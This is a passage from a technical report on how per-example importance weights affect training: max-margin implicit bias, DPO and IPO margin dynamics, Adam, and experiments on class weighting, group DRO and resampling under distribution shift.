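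On separable data this loss has no finite minimizer, because adding a separating vector to $\theta$ always lowers every term. The gradient is therefore never zero at a finite $\theta$. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient toward zero, so the parameters must grow without limit. The same argument holds when the terms have positive weights.

Any direction that separates the data would bring the loss to zero. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent picks a particular one:

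$$\theta(t) = \hat\theta\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \|\theta\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; \theta\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and the residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-margin solution used in support vector machines. Among all parameter vectors of a given length, the one in the direction of $\hat\theta$ gives the worst-classified example the largest margin.

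Gradient descent ends up there because an example with a large margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to about $e^{-m}$. An example with a margin of 20 therefore contributes about 1/22,000 as much as one with a margin of 10. As the parameters grow, the differences between margins grow too, until only the examples with the smallest margins, called the support vectors, still contribute noticeably. Training keeps raising their margins together.

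A weight makes little difference to this contest, because multiplying an example's pull by $w$ is the same as subtracting $\log w$ from its margin: $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}$. A weight of 10 subtracts about 2.3, which is a lot when margins are around 1 but very little when they are around 1,000.

A weight of 10 is equivalent to ten copies of the example, and the theorem covers datasets with copies. Writing the constraint $\theta\cdot x_i \ge 1$ ten times restricts $\theta$ no more than writing it once, so $\hat\theta$ stays the same.

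### How fast the weights fade

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the weighted result directly. They scale the weights to sum to one and let $M$ bound how extreme they can be. If $u^*$ is the maximum-margin direction, scaled to length one, then up to a constant factor

$$\left\|\frac{\theta(t)}{\|\theta(t)\|} - u^*\right\| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\|w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\log t},$$

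where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest achievable margin, and $p^*_i$ is example $i$'s share in the maximum-margin solution, which is zero unless the example is a support vector. The weights appear only in the numerator. They affect how quickly training approaches the limit, but not the limit itself or the $1/\log t$ rate.

The divergence term is smaller when the weights resemble $p^*$. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are support vectors with equal shares of $p^*$. With equal weights on all 1,000 examples, the divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6. Putting half the total weight on those ten reduces it to $\log 2$, or 0.7. Extra weight on hard examples should therefore speed up training, and it did in the paper's small experiments. The constants in the formula are only a rough guide, though, because the proof gets the $1/\log t$ rate from one argument and the divergence term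 from another, which bounds the squared distance.

A $1/\log t$ rate is so slow that halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues saw similar slowness when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's parameter vector only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled because the growing parameters increased the confidence of the remaining wrong predictions. Developers who stop training when validation loss starts to rise would stop long before the direction settles.

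### The same limit for DPO

DPO's margins aren't linear in the parameters of a language model, so the theorem needs an approximation. Sasaki and Sato replace each margin with its first-order expansion around the starting model,

$$m_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i) - \log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0},$$

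where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters since the start. DPO then becomes logistic regression with $\Phi_i$ as the features of pair $i$. If those features are separable, Sasaki and Sato prove, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction. Their loss has no added weights, but fixed positive weights turn it into the problem that Xu, Ye and Ruan solved, so the limit is the same with them.

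In this approximation the parameter change is always a sum of the $\Phi_i$, each multiplied by the total push its pair has received. With weights, that total is

$$A_i(T) = w_i\int_0^T \sigma(-m_i(t))\,dt .$$

A heavily weighted pair produces large updates early in training. These updates raise its margin, which shrinks its built-in factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, and the smaller factor increasingly offsets the weight.

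A single pair shows how this plays out. Suppose a pair's features are orthogonal to those of every other pair, so that no other pair affects its margin. Let $s$ be training time, rescaled by the squared length of $\Phi_i$ (and by any constant in front of the loss). Very small gradient steps then give

$$\frac{dm}{ds} = w\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{w}{1+e^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^m = 1 + w s$$

when the margin starts at zero. For $w = 1$ this is the formula that Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive for DPO. Adding the weight, and the numbers below, are calculations made here and not published results.

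| Rescaled time $s$ | Margin with weight 1 | Margin with weight 10 | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 9.0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.9 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 9.21 | 1.33 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.12 | 1.17 | 2.30 |

In the formula the weight only multiplies $s$, so for an isolated pair a weight of 10 has the same effect as ten times as much training. For example, the weighted pair has the same margin at $s = 0.1$ as the unweighted one at $s = 1$. At the start, the push $w\,\sigma(-m)$ is 5 for the weighted pair and 0.5 for the unweighted one, but by $s = 1{,}000$ it is about 0.001 for both. From then on the two margins grow at nearly the same speed, so the gap between them stays at about $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ while their ratio slowly approaches 1.

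If a dataset contains two such pairs, with features of equal length, and one has a weight of 10, the maximum-margin direction still gives both the same margin. Training approaches that balance very slowly, since at large $s$ the ratio of the two margins is roughly $1 + 1/\log_{10}s$. The ratio falls to 1.1 at $s = 10^{10}$ and to 1.01 only at $s = 10^{100}$. So under plain gradient descent, the theorem is true but is of little use for predicting the result of any run that someone could complete.

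### The gap that never closes

The constant gap isn't peculiar to isolated pairs. Soudry and colleagues also describe the residual $\rho(t)$. For almost all datasets in which the support vectors span the data, it converges to a fixed vector $\tilde\theta$ that satisfies

$$\eta\,\exp(-x_i\cdot\tilde\theta) = \alpha_i \quad\text{for every support vector } i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha_i$ is the coefficient of $x_i$ in $\hat\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Repeating their derivation with weights puts a $w_i$ next to $\eta$. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ don't change, because they depend only on the maximum-margin problem. After long training, the margin of a support vector is therefore

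$$\theta(t)\cdot x_i \;\approx\; \log t + \log w_i + \log(\eta/\alpha_i).$$

Multiplying a support vector's weight by ten permanently adds 2.3 to its margin. The weights of the other examples don't appear in these equations, so under the same conditions even a weight of 100 on one of them has no permanent effect.

A classifier's decisions depend only on the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, and after enough training a bounded residual can't change that sign unless $\hat\theta\cdot x$ is zero, so the literature on classifiers can treat the residual as a technicality. But developers usually sample from a language model, so the size of the log-odds also matters.

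DPO's scaling also magnifies the gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.3 in the margin is a gap of 23 in log-odds, or a factor of $10^{10}$ in the odds. This hardly matters for the trained pair itself late in training. By $s = 1{,}000$, the log-odds have moved by 69 toward the chosen response even with a weight of 1, so the rejected response has negligible probability relative to the chosen one either way.

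It can matter for responses that share parameters with the pair. Imagine two responses outside the training data whose log-odds move a twentieth as far as the trained pair's, and suppose the reference policy gives the first of them only 4.7% of their combined probability. At $s = 1{,}000$, the first response gets 61% if the trained pair had a weight of 1 and 83% if it had a weight of 10. A classifier would choose the first response in both cases, but a sampled model would write the second one more than twice as often in the first case as in the second. At $s = 1{,}000{,}000$ the second response is down to 2.0% and 0.6%. The difference in probability has nearly closed, but the ratio is still about three, which could be important if the second response is harmful and the model answers millions of prompts. (This example, too, is a calculation within the linear approximation.)

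### Squared loss and IPO

With a squared loss, long training can completely erase the effect of the weights. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear models with more parameters than training examples. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, here means ordinary unweighted training. If the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, gradient descent converges to a solution that depends on the features, the targets and the starting point, but not on the weights.

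For squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector $x_i$. The total change in the parameters is therefore a linear combination of $x_1,\dots,x_n$, whatever the example weights are. Many parameter settings fit the data exactly, but only one of them differs from the starting point by such a combination, so if training fits the data, it must end at that setting.

Suppose a linear model has three parameters that start at zero and is trained on two examples, one with features $(1,0,0)$ and target 1, the other with features $(0,1,1)$ and target 2. The first example changes only the first parameter, and the second changes the other two by equal amounts. The settings $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$ would fit the data perfectly, but the only perfect fit training can reach is $(1,1,1)$. The per-example weights affect which example the model fits first.

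The proof by Zhai and colleagues also covers methods that keep changing the weights during training, such as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group of examples has the highest loss. The training loss reaches zero if each weight settles at some positive value and the learning rate is small. They checked this with a linear model trained on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

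IPO has a squared loss, so the result carries over. The following is a derivation made here, not a published result. Use Sasaki and Sato's features $\Phi_i$, start at $\Delta\theta = 0$, and write the weighted loss as

$$L_w(\Delta\theta) = \sum_i w_i\big(\Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta - \tfrac12\big)^2 .$$

Every update is a linear combination of the $\Phi_i$. If these are linearly independent, exactly one such combination gives every pair a margin of $\tfrac12$, and gradient descent with a small learning rate converges to it for any fixed positive weights. It is also the smallest parameter change that gives every pair that margin. The linearized DPO limit is only a direction, that of the smallest parameter change that gives every pair a margin of *at least* some common value. The two directions are the same if every pair is a support vector.

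IPO leaves no permanent gap between the margins of examples with different weights. For an isolated pair with weight $w$, the margin is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-2ws})$. At $s = 0.1$, the margin is 0.09 with a weight of 1 and 0.43 with a weight of 10. At $s = 1$, the margins are 0.43 and 0.50, and by $s = 10$ they differ by about a billionth.

Convergence can take much longer when pairs almost conflict. Suppose two similar prompts have opposite preferences, so that their feature vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with length 1 and an inner product of −0.99. A small difference between the prompts still allows a perfect fit, so the theorem applies. If the first pair has a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1, however, their margins are about 0.41 and −0.40 at $s = 0.2$, close to the compromise that the weights would impose if the pairs conflicted outright. The second margin doesn't become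 positive until $s \approx 16$, and it needs until about $s = 61$ to reach 0.4. With equal weights it would never have been negative. Here the weights have no effect on the final solution, but until $s \approx 16$ they make the model prefer the wrong response to the second prompt. (These figures come from solving the linearized equations, not from a published experiment.)

### From linear models to networks

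Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss theorem to very wide fully connected networks. Such networks barely change their internal features during training, so a linear approximation around the starting point stays accurate. At any test input, the difference between the outputs of networks trained with and without per-example weights shrinks to zero as the width grows. The proof assumes that the per-example weights settle at positive values, the learning rate is small, and the output layer starts at zero. Zhai and colleagues adopted the last condition after finding an error in an earlier proof of the linear approximation.

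For the logistic loss, the maximum-margin limit has been proved for linear models with changing weights, but the proof does not extend to wide networks because the parameters must go to infinity, which takes them outside the region where the linear approximation holds. DPO's limit therefore has weaker support than IPO's. IPO can reach its target with a finite and perhaps small parameter change, while Sasaki and Sato's lemma describes what happens after an infinite one. Neither result covers transformers, the networks used in today's language models.

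The logistic result covers changing weights only if no example's share of the weight fades to zero. In preference tuning, WPO's ideal weight includes the policy's probability of the rejected response, which must go to zero if the margin grows forever. Some pairs' weights could fade much faster than others', and then the theorem wouldn't apply.

Xu, Ye and Ruan study nonlinear networks by adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters and letting it shrink to zero. If the network can separate the data, the smallest margin (after rescaling the parameters to length one) approaches the same maximum for any bounded example weights. Their proof covers networks in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, which excludes bias terms. Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many maximum-margin solutions. Two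 sets of example weights could therefore lead to networks with the same smallest margin but different responses to new prompts.

All of this assumes that one model can fit every example. If labels contradict each other or a penalty on the parameters stays in place, the example weights can keep affecting the model however long it trains.

### Measured margins and Adam

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested the predicted difference between the two losses by tuning Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.1$. They report log-probability ratios, which are margins divided by $\beta$, so IPO's target of $\tfrac12$ becomes 5. After 2,000 steps, DPO's ratio had reached 1,540 and was still rising, while IPO's fluctuated around 5. On six more models from five families, DPO reached 204 to 629 and IPO stayed near 5. On other datasets, IPO's ratio stayed bounded, as predicted,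 but well short of its target. It was close to 0 on the full MATH dataset and 1.1 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Weights could still matter in runs that stop short of the target.

DPO's margins grew much faster than the isolated-pair formula allows. A ratio of 1,540 is a margin of about 154, which would take a rescaled time of around $10^{67}$ to reach under plain gradient descent. The likely explanation is that these runs used a version of Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Gradients shrink once margins are large, but Adam's steps don't shrink with them. At a margin of 154, a permanent gap of 2.3 is only 1.5% of the total, so Adam could make the weights' effect fade within a run of ordinary length, at least relative to the margins.

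Adam also changes what a weight does at the start of training. If only one pair affects a certain parameter, multiplying that pair's loss by ten multiplies both the gradient and the running average Adam divides it by by the same factor, so the weight has no effect on that parameter even at the first step. This is a derivation, and it ignores a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator. Under Adam, weights work by changing how much each pair influences a parameter relative to other pairs. Since pairs share most of a language model's parameters, weights could still have a substantial effect.

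Adam also changes the limiting direction. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that a linear classifier trained with full-batch Adam converges to the direction that maximizes the margin when the size of the largest parameter is limited, rather than the length of the parameter vector. With one example whose features are $(3,1)$, gradient descent moves along $(3,1)$ and Adam ends up moving along $(1,1)$. The argument from copies applies here as well, so fixed weights still don't affect the limiting direction.

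For suitable learning-rate schedules, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the distance to that limit shrinks at a rate close to $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore takes about eight times as many steps, whereas gradient descent would need the square of the original number of steps. But the bound also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a model with billions of them it guarantees nothing within a training run of realistic length.

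In theory, the limit Adam reaches also depends on the constant in its denominator, usually $10^{-8}$. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that with this constant Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent and reaches the same limit, because the gradients become small compared with the constant. They argue that training seldom gets that far, and in their simulations the theory without the constant described Adam better.

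Language-model training also uses small batches, which can change the limit again. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analyzed Adam with one example per step. They constructed datasets on which it converges to gradient descent's maximum-margin direction instead of full-batch Adam's. On other datasets it can converge to a direction that differs from both and depends on the data. The limit changes because Adam's running average now adds up the squares of individual gradients instead of squaring their sum.

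This breaks the equivalence between weights and copies. Ten copies of an example with gradient $g$ contribute $10g^2$ to the sum of squares over an epoch, while one example with a weight of 10 contributes $100g^2$. The short proof that weights drop out therefore fails for small-batch Adam. Baek and colleagues prove a related result for their special datasets, where Adam's updates amount to gradient descent with changing example weights. The direction still converges to the maximum-margin one if those weights stay between two positive bounds. It is not yet known whether per-example weights disappear from small-batch Adam's limit for general data.

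## What have experiments under distribution shift found?

Researchers have tested the theory mostly on classifiers under distribution shift, where the mix of inputs or labels in the training data differs from the mix the model will face. Whether such a shift calls for importance weights depends first on the model, and then on training dynamics.

### When weighting should help

Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, with enough data, the standard importance weights are best if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Equal weights are best for a correctly specified model, also with enough data.

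A small example (calculated here) shows why. Suppose that $y = x^2$, that $x$ is always 1 or 2, and that the model is a line through the origin, $y = ax$. In training, 90% of the inputs are 1s, but in the target distribution 90% are 2s. An unweighted least-squares fit gives $a = 1.31$ and a mean squared error of 1.73 on the target distribution. Importance weights of 1/9 for the 1s and 9 for the 2s give $a = 1.97$ and an error of 0.10. No line through the origin passes through both points, so the weights determine which point the line fits more closely. The model $y = ax^2$ would fit both points exactly with any positive weights.

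If the outcomes are noisy, weights also have a cost, because the fit relies heavily on a few examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all observations are equally noisy, a weighted average of them is as variable as an ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ observations. With equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}} = n$, and if one weight is much larger than the rest combined, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1.

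Suppose a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs has the earlier mix of 90% chat and 10% code, with weights of 0.56 and 5. Its effective sample size is 21,600, so an estimate of an average over the target mix is only as precise as one from 21,600 pairs drawn from that mix. Estimates for code alone lose no precision, since all 6,000 code pairs have the same weight.

Milder weights increase the effective sample size but correct less of the distribution shift. Kimura and Hino describe a version that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the effective sample size in this example rises to 48,000, but code gets only 25% of the total weight instead of 50%. Capping the weights at 3 gives an effective sample size of 32,600, with 37.5% of the weight on code. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira proposed choosing among such weightings with a criterion that estimates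 the expected loss.

Later work strengthened both halves of the classical result. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that for a broad class of correctly specified models and large enough samples, no method can beat unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In one of their examples, linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the unweighted estimator's error rises by 40% if there are ten dimensions and the center of the target inputs moves by two standard deviations. Importance weights would multiply the resulting error by 48, according to this report's calculation from the standard large-sample formula. For some misspecified models, however, weighted training converges to the right answer and unweighted training does not.

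Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, show that even a very flexible model can be misspecified. They analyze kernel ridge regression, which can behave like anything from a linear model to one with infinitely many parameters. Such a model is misspecified if, for example, it can represent only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. With more data, a misspecified model approaches the best approximation for the input distribution that the weights imply, so weights that imply the wrong distribution lead to the wrong approximation. If the model is well specified, these approximations coincide, and one may as well choose weights that keep the variance low.

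These results describe models whose estimates settle down as the data grow, not deep networks that fit every training example, noise included.

### Class weights in deep networks

Byrd and Lipton ran the best-known test in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They used 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, made by reducing one class's weight in powers of two. For each weighting, they trained networks with nine random seeds for 1,000 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent, and recorded the fraction of test images labelled as dogs.

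Early in training, this fraction closely followed the weights. The differences between weightings then shrank, and by the end most gave the same result as equal weights. The same thing happened on images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes and on random noise, neither of which has a correct answer. The differences started to fade only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, as the maximum-margin explanation predicts. The pattern also held with Adam.

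Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed about individual images. For each weighting, they took a majority vote over the nine seeds. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label. Among networks with the same weighting but different seeds, agreement averaged 78%. On the other eight classes, the figures were 74% and 71%. Changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the seed, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because a majority vote removes much of the randomness between seeds, which raises agreement across weightings.

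Counting labels can also miss differences in confidence, such as the permanent gap in margins that the linear theory predicts (about 5.5 for a weight of 256). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the weights' effect on decisions fades, but weaker evidence about their effect on probabilities.

Nearly every image plainly shows either a cat or a dog, so the weights may have had nothing to change. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. An image of a cat then has a 95% chance of being labelled a cat, odds of 19 to 1. If dog labels get more than 19 times the weight of cat labels, the ideal classifier calls every image a dog (derived here). The weights still had no meaningful effect on the fraction of images classified as dogs. The networks could memorize each label, right or wrong, so they never had to trade off conflicting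 labels. This experiment is a closer parallel to preference data, in which a pair usually has only one label even if judges would disagree about it.

Byrd and Lipton's test on text suggests that the weights' effect may fade too late for the fading to matter in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, to detect whether two sentences are paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the fraction of pairs classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so a model trained for the usual time would still show the weights' effect. BERT is tiny by current standards and was used here as a classifier, so the number of epochs may not carry over to preference tuning. In 2024, Kimura and Hino wrote that the behavior of importance weighting in large language models was still not understood.

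In another experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave one class a different weight from the other nine, in both the training loss and the test score. Weighted training improved the score early on, but the benefit wore off. Some networks took up to 200 epochs to settle, whereas an earlier study that reported success with such weights had trained for only 10.

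### Regularization and missing examples

How much the weights' effect fades depends on how the network is trained. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the parameters' squared size to the loss, preserved part of the effect. They suggest that it stops the parameters from growing to the point where only the support vectors matter. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, doesn't limit the parameters this way, and networks trained with it behaved like unregularized ones.

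A developer who wants one class to count four times as much can set its weight to four, but the size of the effect also depends on the penalty coefficient, which the importance-weighting formula does not determine.

Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from each batch, helped preserve the effect of the example weights. A residual network with batch normalization still showed the effect after 1,000 epochs, but without it the effect faded as in the simpler networks. Byrd and Lipton couldn't fully explain this difference. Batch normalization counteracts parameter growth in every layer but the last, yet the last layer's parameters still became large.

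Removing training examples had a lasting effect on the networks' predictions, but weighting examples did not. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog images from the training set, the trained networks assigned more test images to the class that remained complete. Giving the complete class less weight did not correct this imbalance.

As in the theory, a small weight differs from a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting the image, because the network eventually has to fit any image that keeps some weight. The two kinds of "resampling" should therefore have different effects. The effect of duplicating rare examples should fade much as the effect of weighting does, whereas deleting common examples changes which data the network must fit. For preference tuning, filtering out pairs could thus have a more lasting effect than giving them a small weight, though the model also loses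 whatever it could have learned from them.

### A replication in 2025

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the main experiments with the same convolutional architecture, seven weightings from 128:1 to 1:128, and three seeds. The fraction of test images classified as dogs converged to about half for every weighting by around epoch 230. It converged to about 0.3 on images from the other eight classes and to nearly zero on random noise. An L2 penalty again preserved some of the weighting's effect, but dropout did not.

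Vo also found that weights can matter for one model and not for another trained on the same data. The data were points arranged in two interlocking crescents that no straight line can separate. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network separated the crescents perfectly under every weighting, and its final predictions didn't depend on the weights.

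The replication's L2 results differed from the original's. When cats and dogs were imbalanced by ratios of up to 16:1, weights didn't correct the imbalance, with or without an L2 penalty. On linearly separable points, the penalty made little visible difference by epoch 10,000, whereas Byrd and Lipton had seen the boundary shift. Vo suggests that the varying total number of training images might explain the first result. Different learning rates could also have contributed, since Vo used a much lower one for the separable points. Either way, adding some L2 penalty doesn't reliably restore the weights' effect.

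When one crescent had ten times as many points as the other, weights helped even the neural network. This small network and the convolutional one gave opposite results on imbalanced data, and it is unclear why.

Vo also tested a shift in inputs. The classes were animals and vehicles, and the ratio of cats to dogs (or cars to trucks) differed between training and test data. Validation accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, even for the comparison model trained without a shift, so this test cannot show whether weights help.

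### Rare groups

Average accuracy can hide failures on a small part of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied cases where a misleading feature usually predicts the right label. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words such as "never" tend to signal a contradiction. The smallest group there contains pairs that have such a word but whose first sentence implies the second.

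The experiments compared ordinary training with group DRO, which adjusts the weights during training to emphasize the group on which the model does worst. The table gives each model's test accuracy on its worst group.

| Dataset and method | Trained to convergence | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
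| CelebA, ordinary | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 65.7% | not reported | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4% | not reported | 77.7% |

After training to convergence with standard settings, both methods had nearly perfect training accuracy on every group, and group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. On the third, Waterbirds, it gained 17 points even though both models fit the training data perfectly. Shifting weights can therefore influence which perfect fit a network reaches, as the theory for nonlinear networks allows.

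With a strong L2 penalty or early stopping, the networks could no longer fit everything, so fitting some groups better meant fitting others worse. Ordinary training then fit the rare groups poorly. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, its training accuracy on the worst group was only 36%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularization alone hurt performance on the rare groups, and the large gains appeared only when it was combined with changing weights. Early-stopped group DRO lost only one to three points of average accuracy relative to ordinary training.

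Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1 for CelebA and to 1 for Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, the one text dataset, a stronger penalty didn't help, and only early stopping produced a gain.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler method than group DRO, sampling from each group equally often, and tuned the L2 penalty and stopping time for each method. On images, equal sampling achieved much of group DRO's improvement. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. But equal sampling did not help on MultiNLI, where the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%.

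Fixed balancing can fail because giving groups equal influence doesn't give them equal losses. Some groups are harder to fit, and some generalize worse. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, accuracy fell from training to test data by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Adjusting group DRO to aim for a lower training loss on small groups raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex loss for which no fixed weights lead to the solution with the best worst-group loss.

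The gains required knowing each training example's group, which was defined partly by its label. The weights were therefore label-dependent in the sense used for preference pairs. For example, an image of a waterbird on land gets a large weight, but the same image labelled as a landbird would get a small one. These results provide little evidence about label-independent weights.

### Weights or resampled batches?

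Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by sampling because earlier work had found this more effective than similar methods. An and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in stochastic gradient descent. If a group makes up a share $f$ of the data but should account for a larger share $a$ of the loss, its weight is $a/f$. With one example per step, weighting and resampling give the same average gradient, but weighting is noisier because it takes rare, large steps for the group. The group's contribution to the average squared gradient is proportional to $a^2/f$ with weighting and to $a$ with resampling, so it is $a/f$ times as large with weighting.

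An example with a single parameter $\theta$ and two groups illustrates the consequences. The first group's loss is lowest at $-1$ and flat for positive $\theta$, and the second group's loss is lowest at $+1$ and flat for negative $\theta$. The groups should count for 40% and 60%, which makes $+1$ the better solution. But the second group makes up only 10% of the data, so it gets a weight of 6.

With a learning rate of 0.5, a weighted step on the second group multiplies the distance from $+1$ by $1 - 0.5\times 6 = -2$, so it overshoots and ends up twice as far away on the other side. With resampling, a step on that group halves the distance. In the simulation, a weighted run that started at 1.1 moved to the worse solution at $-1$ within a few steps, while a resampled run that started at 2.0 stayed close to $+1$.

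The stability conditions imply that, near $+1$, the learning rate must stay below 1/3 with weights but only below 2 with resampling, a sixfold difference that matches the weight. A small learning rate doesn't always solve the problem. In a second example, with a learning rate of 0.12, gradient noise eventually carried the weighted run from the better solution to the worse one.

Both examples use one data point per step, and larger batches average out most of the extra noise. Extending the first calculation to batches of 64 gives limits of about 2.9 with weights and 3.3 with resampling. This extension was derived for this report and is not a published result. Language-model developers who use large batches should therefore see much less of this instability, unless a few extreme weights dominate a batch.

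An and colleagues nevertheless found that resampling did better than weighting with batches of 100 and the Adam optimizer. They trained a three-layer network for five epochs to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account. The data had 4,640 positive examples and 36,548 negative ones. Averaged over ten runs, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with resampling. In a second test on California house prices, the mean squared error was about 104,000 without correction, 90,000 to 94,000 with weights and 80,000 with resampling.

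The theory for plain stochastic gradient descent probably doesn't account for all of this, since small-batch Adam doesn't treat weights and copies alike. Training length may also confound the bank experiment. Duplicating positive examples until the classes are equal makes the dataset about 77% larger, so five epochs contain correspondingly more steps. The resampled model also had the lowest training loss, as expected after longer training. A fair comparison of weighted and resampled preference pairs would need to match the number of steps and tune the learning rate for each method.

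## Which training choices keep weights effective?

Weights have a lasting effect on the fit when the model can't satisfy all the examples at once. In the simplest case, two judges give opposite labels to the same preference pair. If the first label has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, about 1.1, in favor of the first label, and more training doesn't change that. If the two labels belong to unrelated pairs, both margins can grow, and the weights mainly affect how fast they grow.

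### Conflicts in the data

Xu, Ye and Ruan prove a general version of this for linear classifiers whose training data contain some conflicts. An example belongs to the separable part of the data if some change in the parameters raises its margin without lowering any other example's margin. The remaining examples form the non-separable part. Let $S$ be the set of parameter directions that the features of the non-separable examples span. Within $S$, gradient descent converges to

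$$\tilde\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{non-sep}}(\theta, w),$$

the finite and unique minimizer of the weighted loss on the non-separable examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In the directions at right angles to $S$, the parameters grow forever, and the weights don't affect the direction of that growth.

For example (calculated here), a model has parameters $(a, b)$ and is trained on three examples with features $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first two conflict directly. If the first has weight 3 and the others have weight 1, $a$ settles at $\log 3$, while $b$ grows without limit to fit the third. The third example's weight has no effect on the final value of $a$.

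A new input with features $(-1, 0.1)$ has the score $-a + 0.1b$. Because $b$ keeps growing, the score eventually turns positive, but only once $b$ exceeds 11, which takes a rescaled training time of more than 100,000 under plain gradient descent. With equal weights, $a$ would have settled at zero and the score would have turned positive much sooner. A conflict in one part of the data can therefore affect predictions on other inputs for a long time.

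Learning the example weights during training doesn't create a conflict. Xu, Ye and Ruan trained a classifier together with a second model that set each example's weight within fixed bounds. The learned weights correlated with the margins at first, but all approached the same constant as training continued.

### Penalties and early stopping

An L2 penalty makes examples compete even if their labels are compatible. Tuning then minimizes

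$$L_w(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

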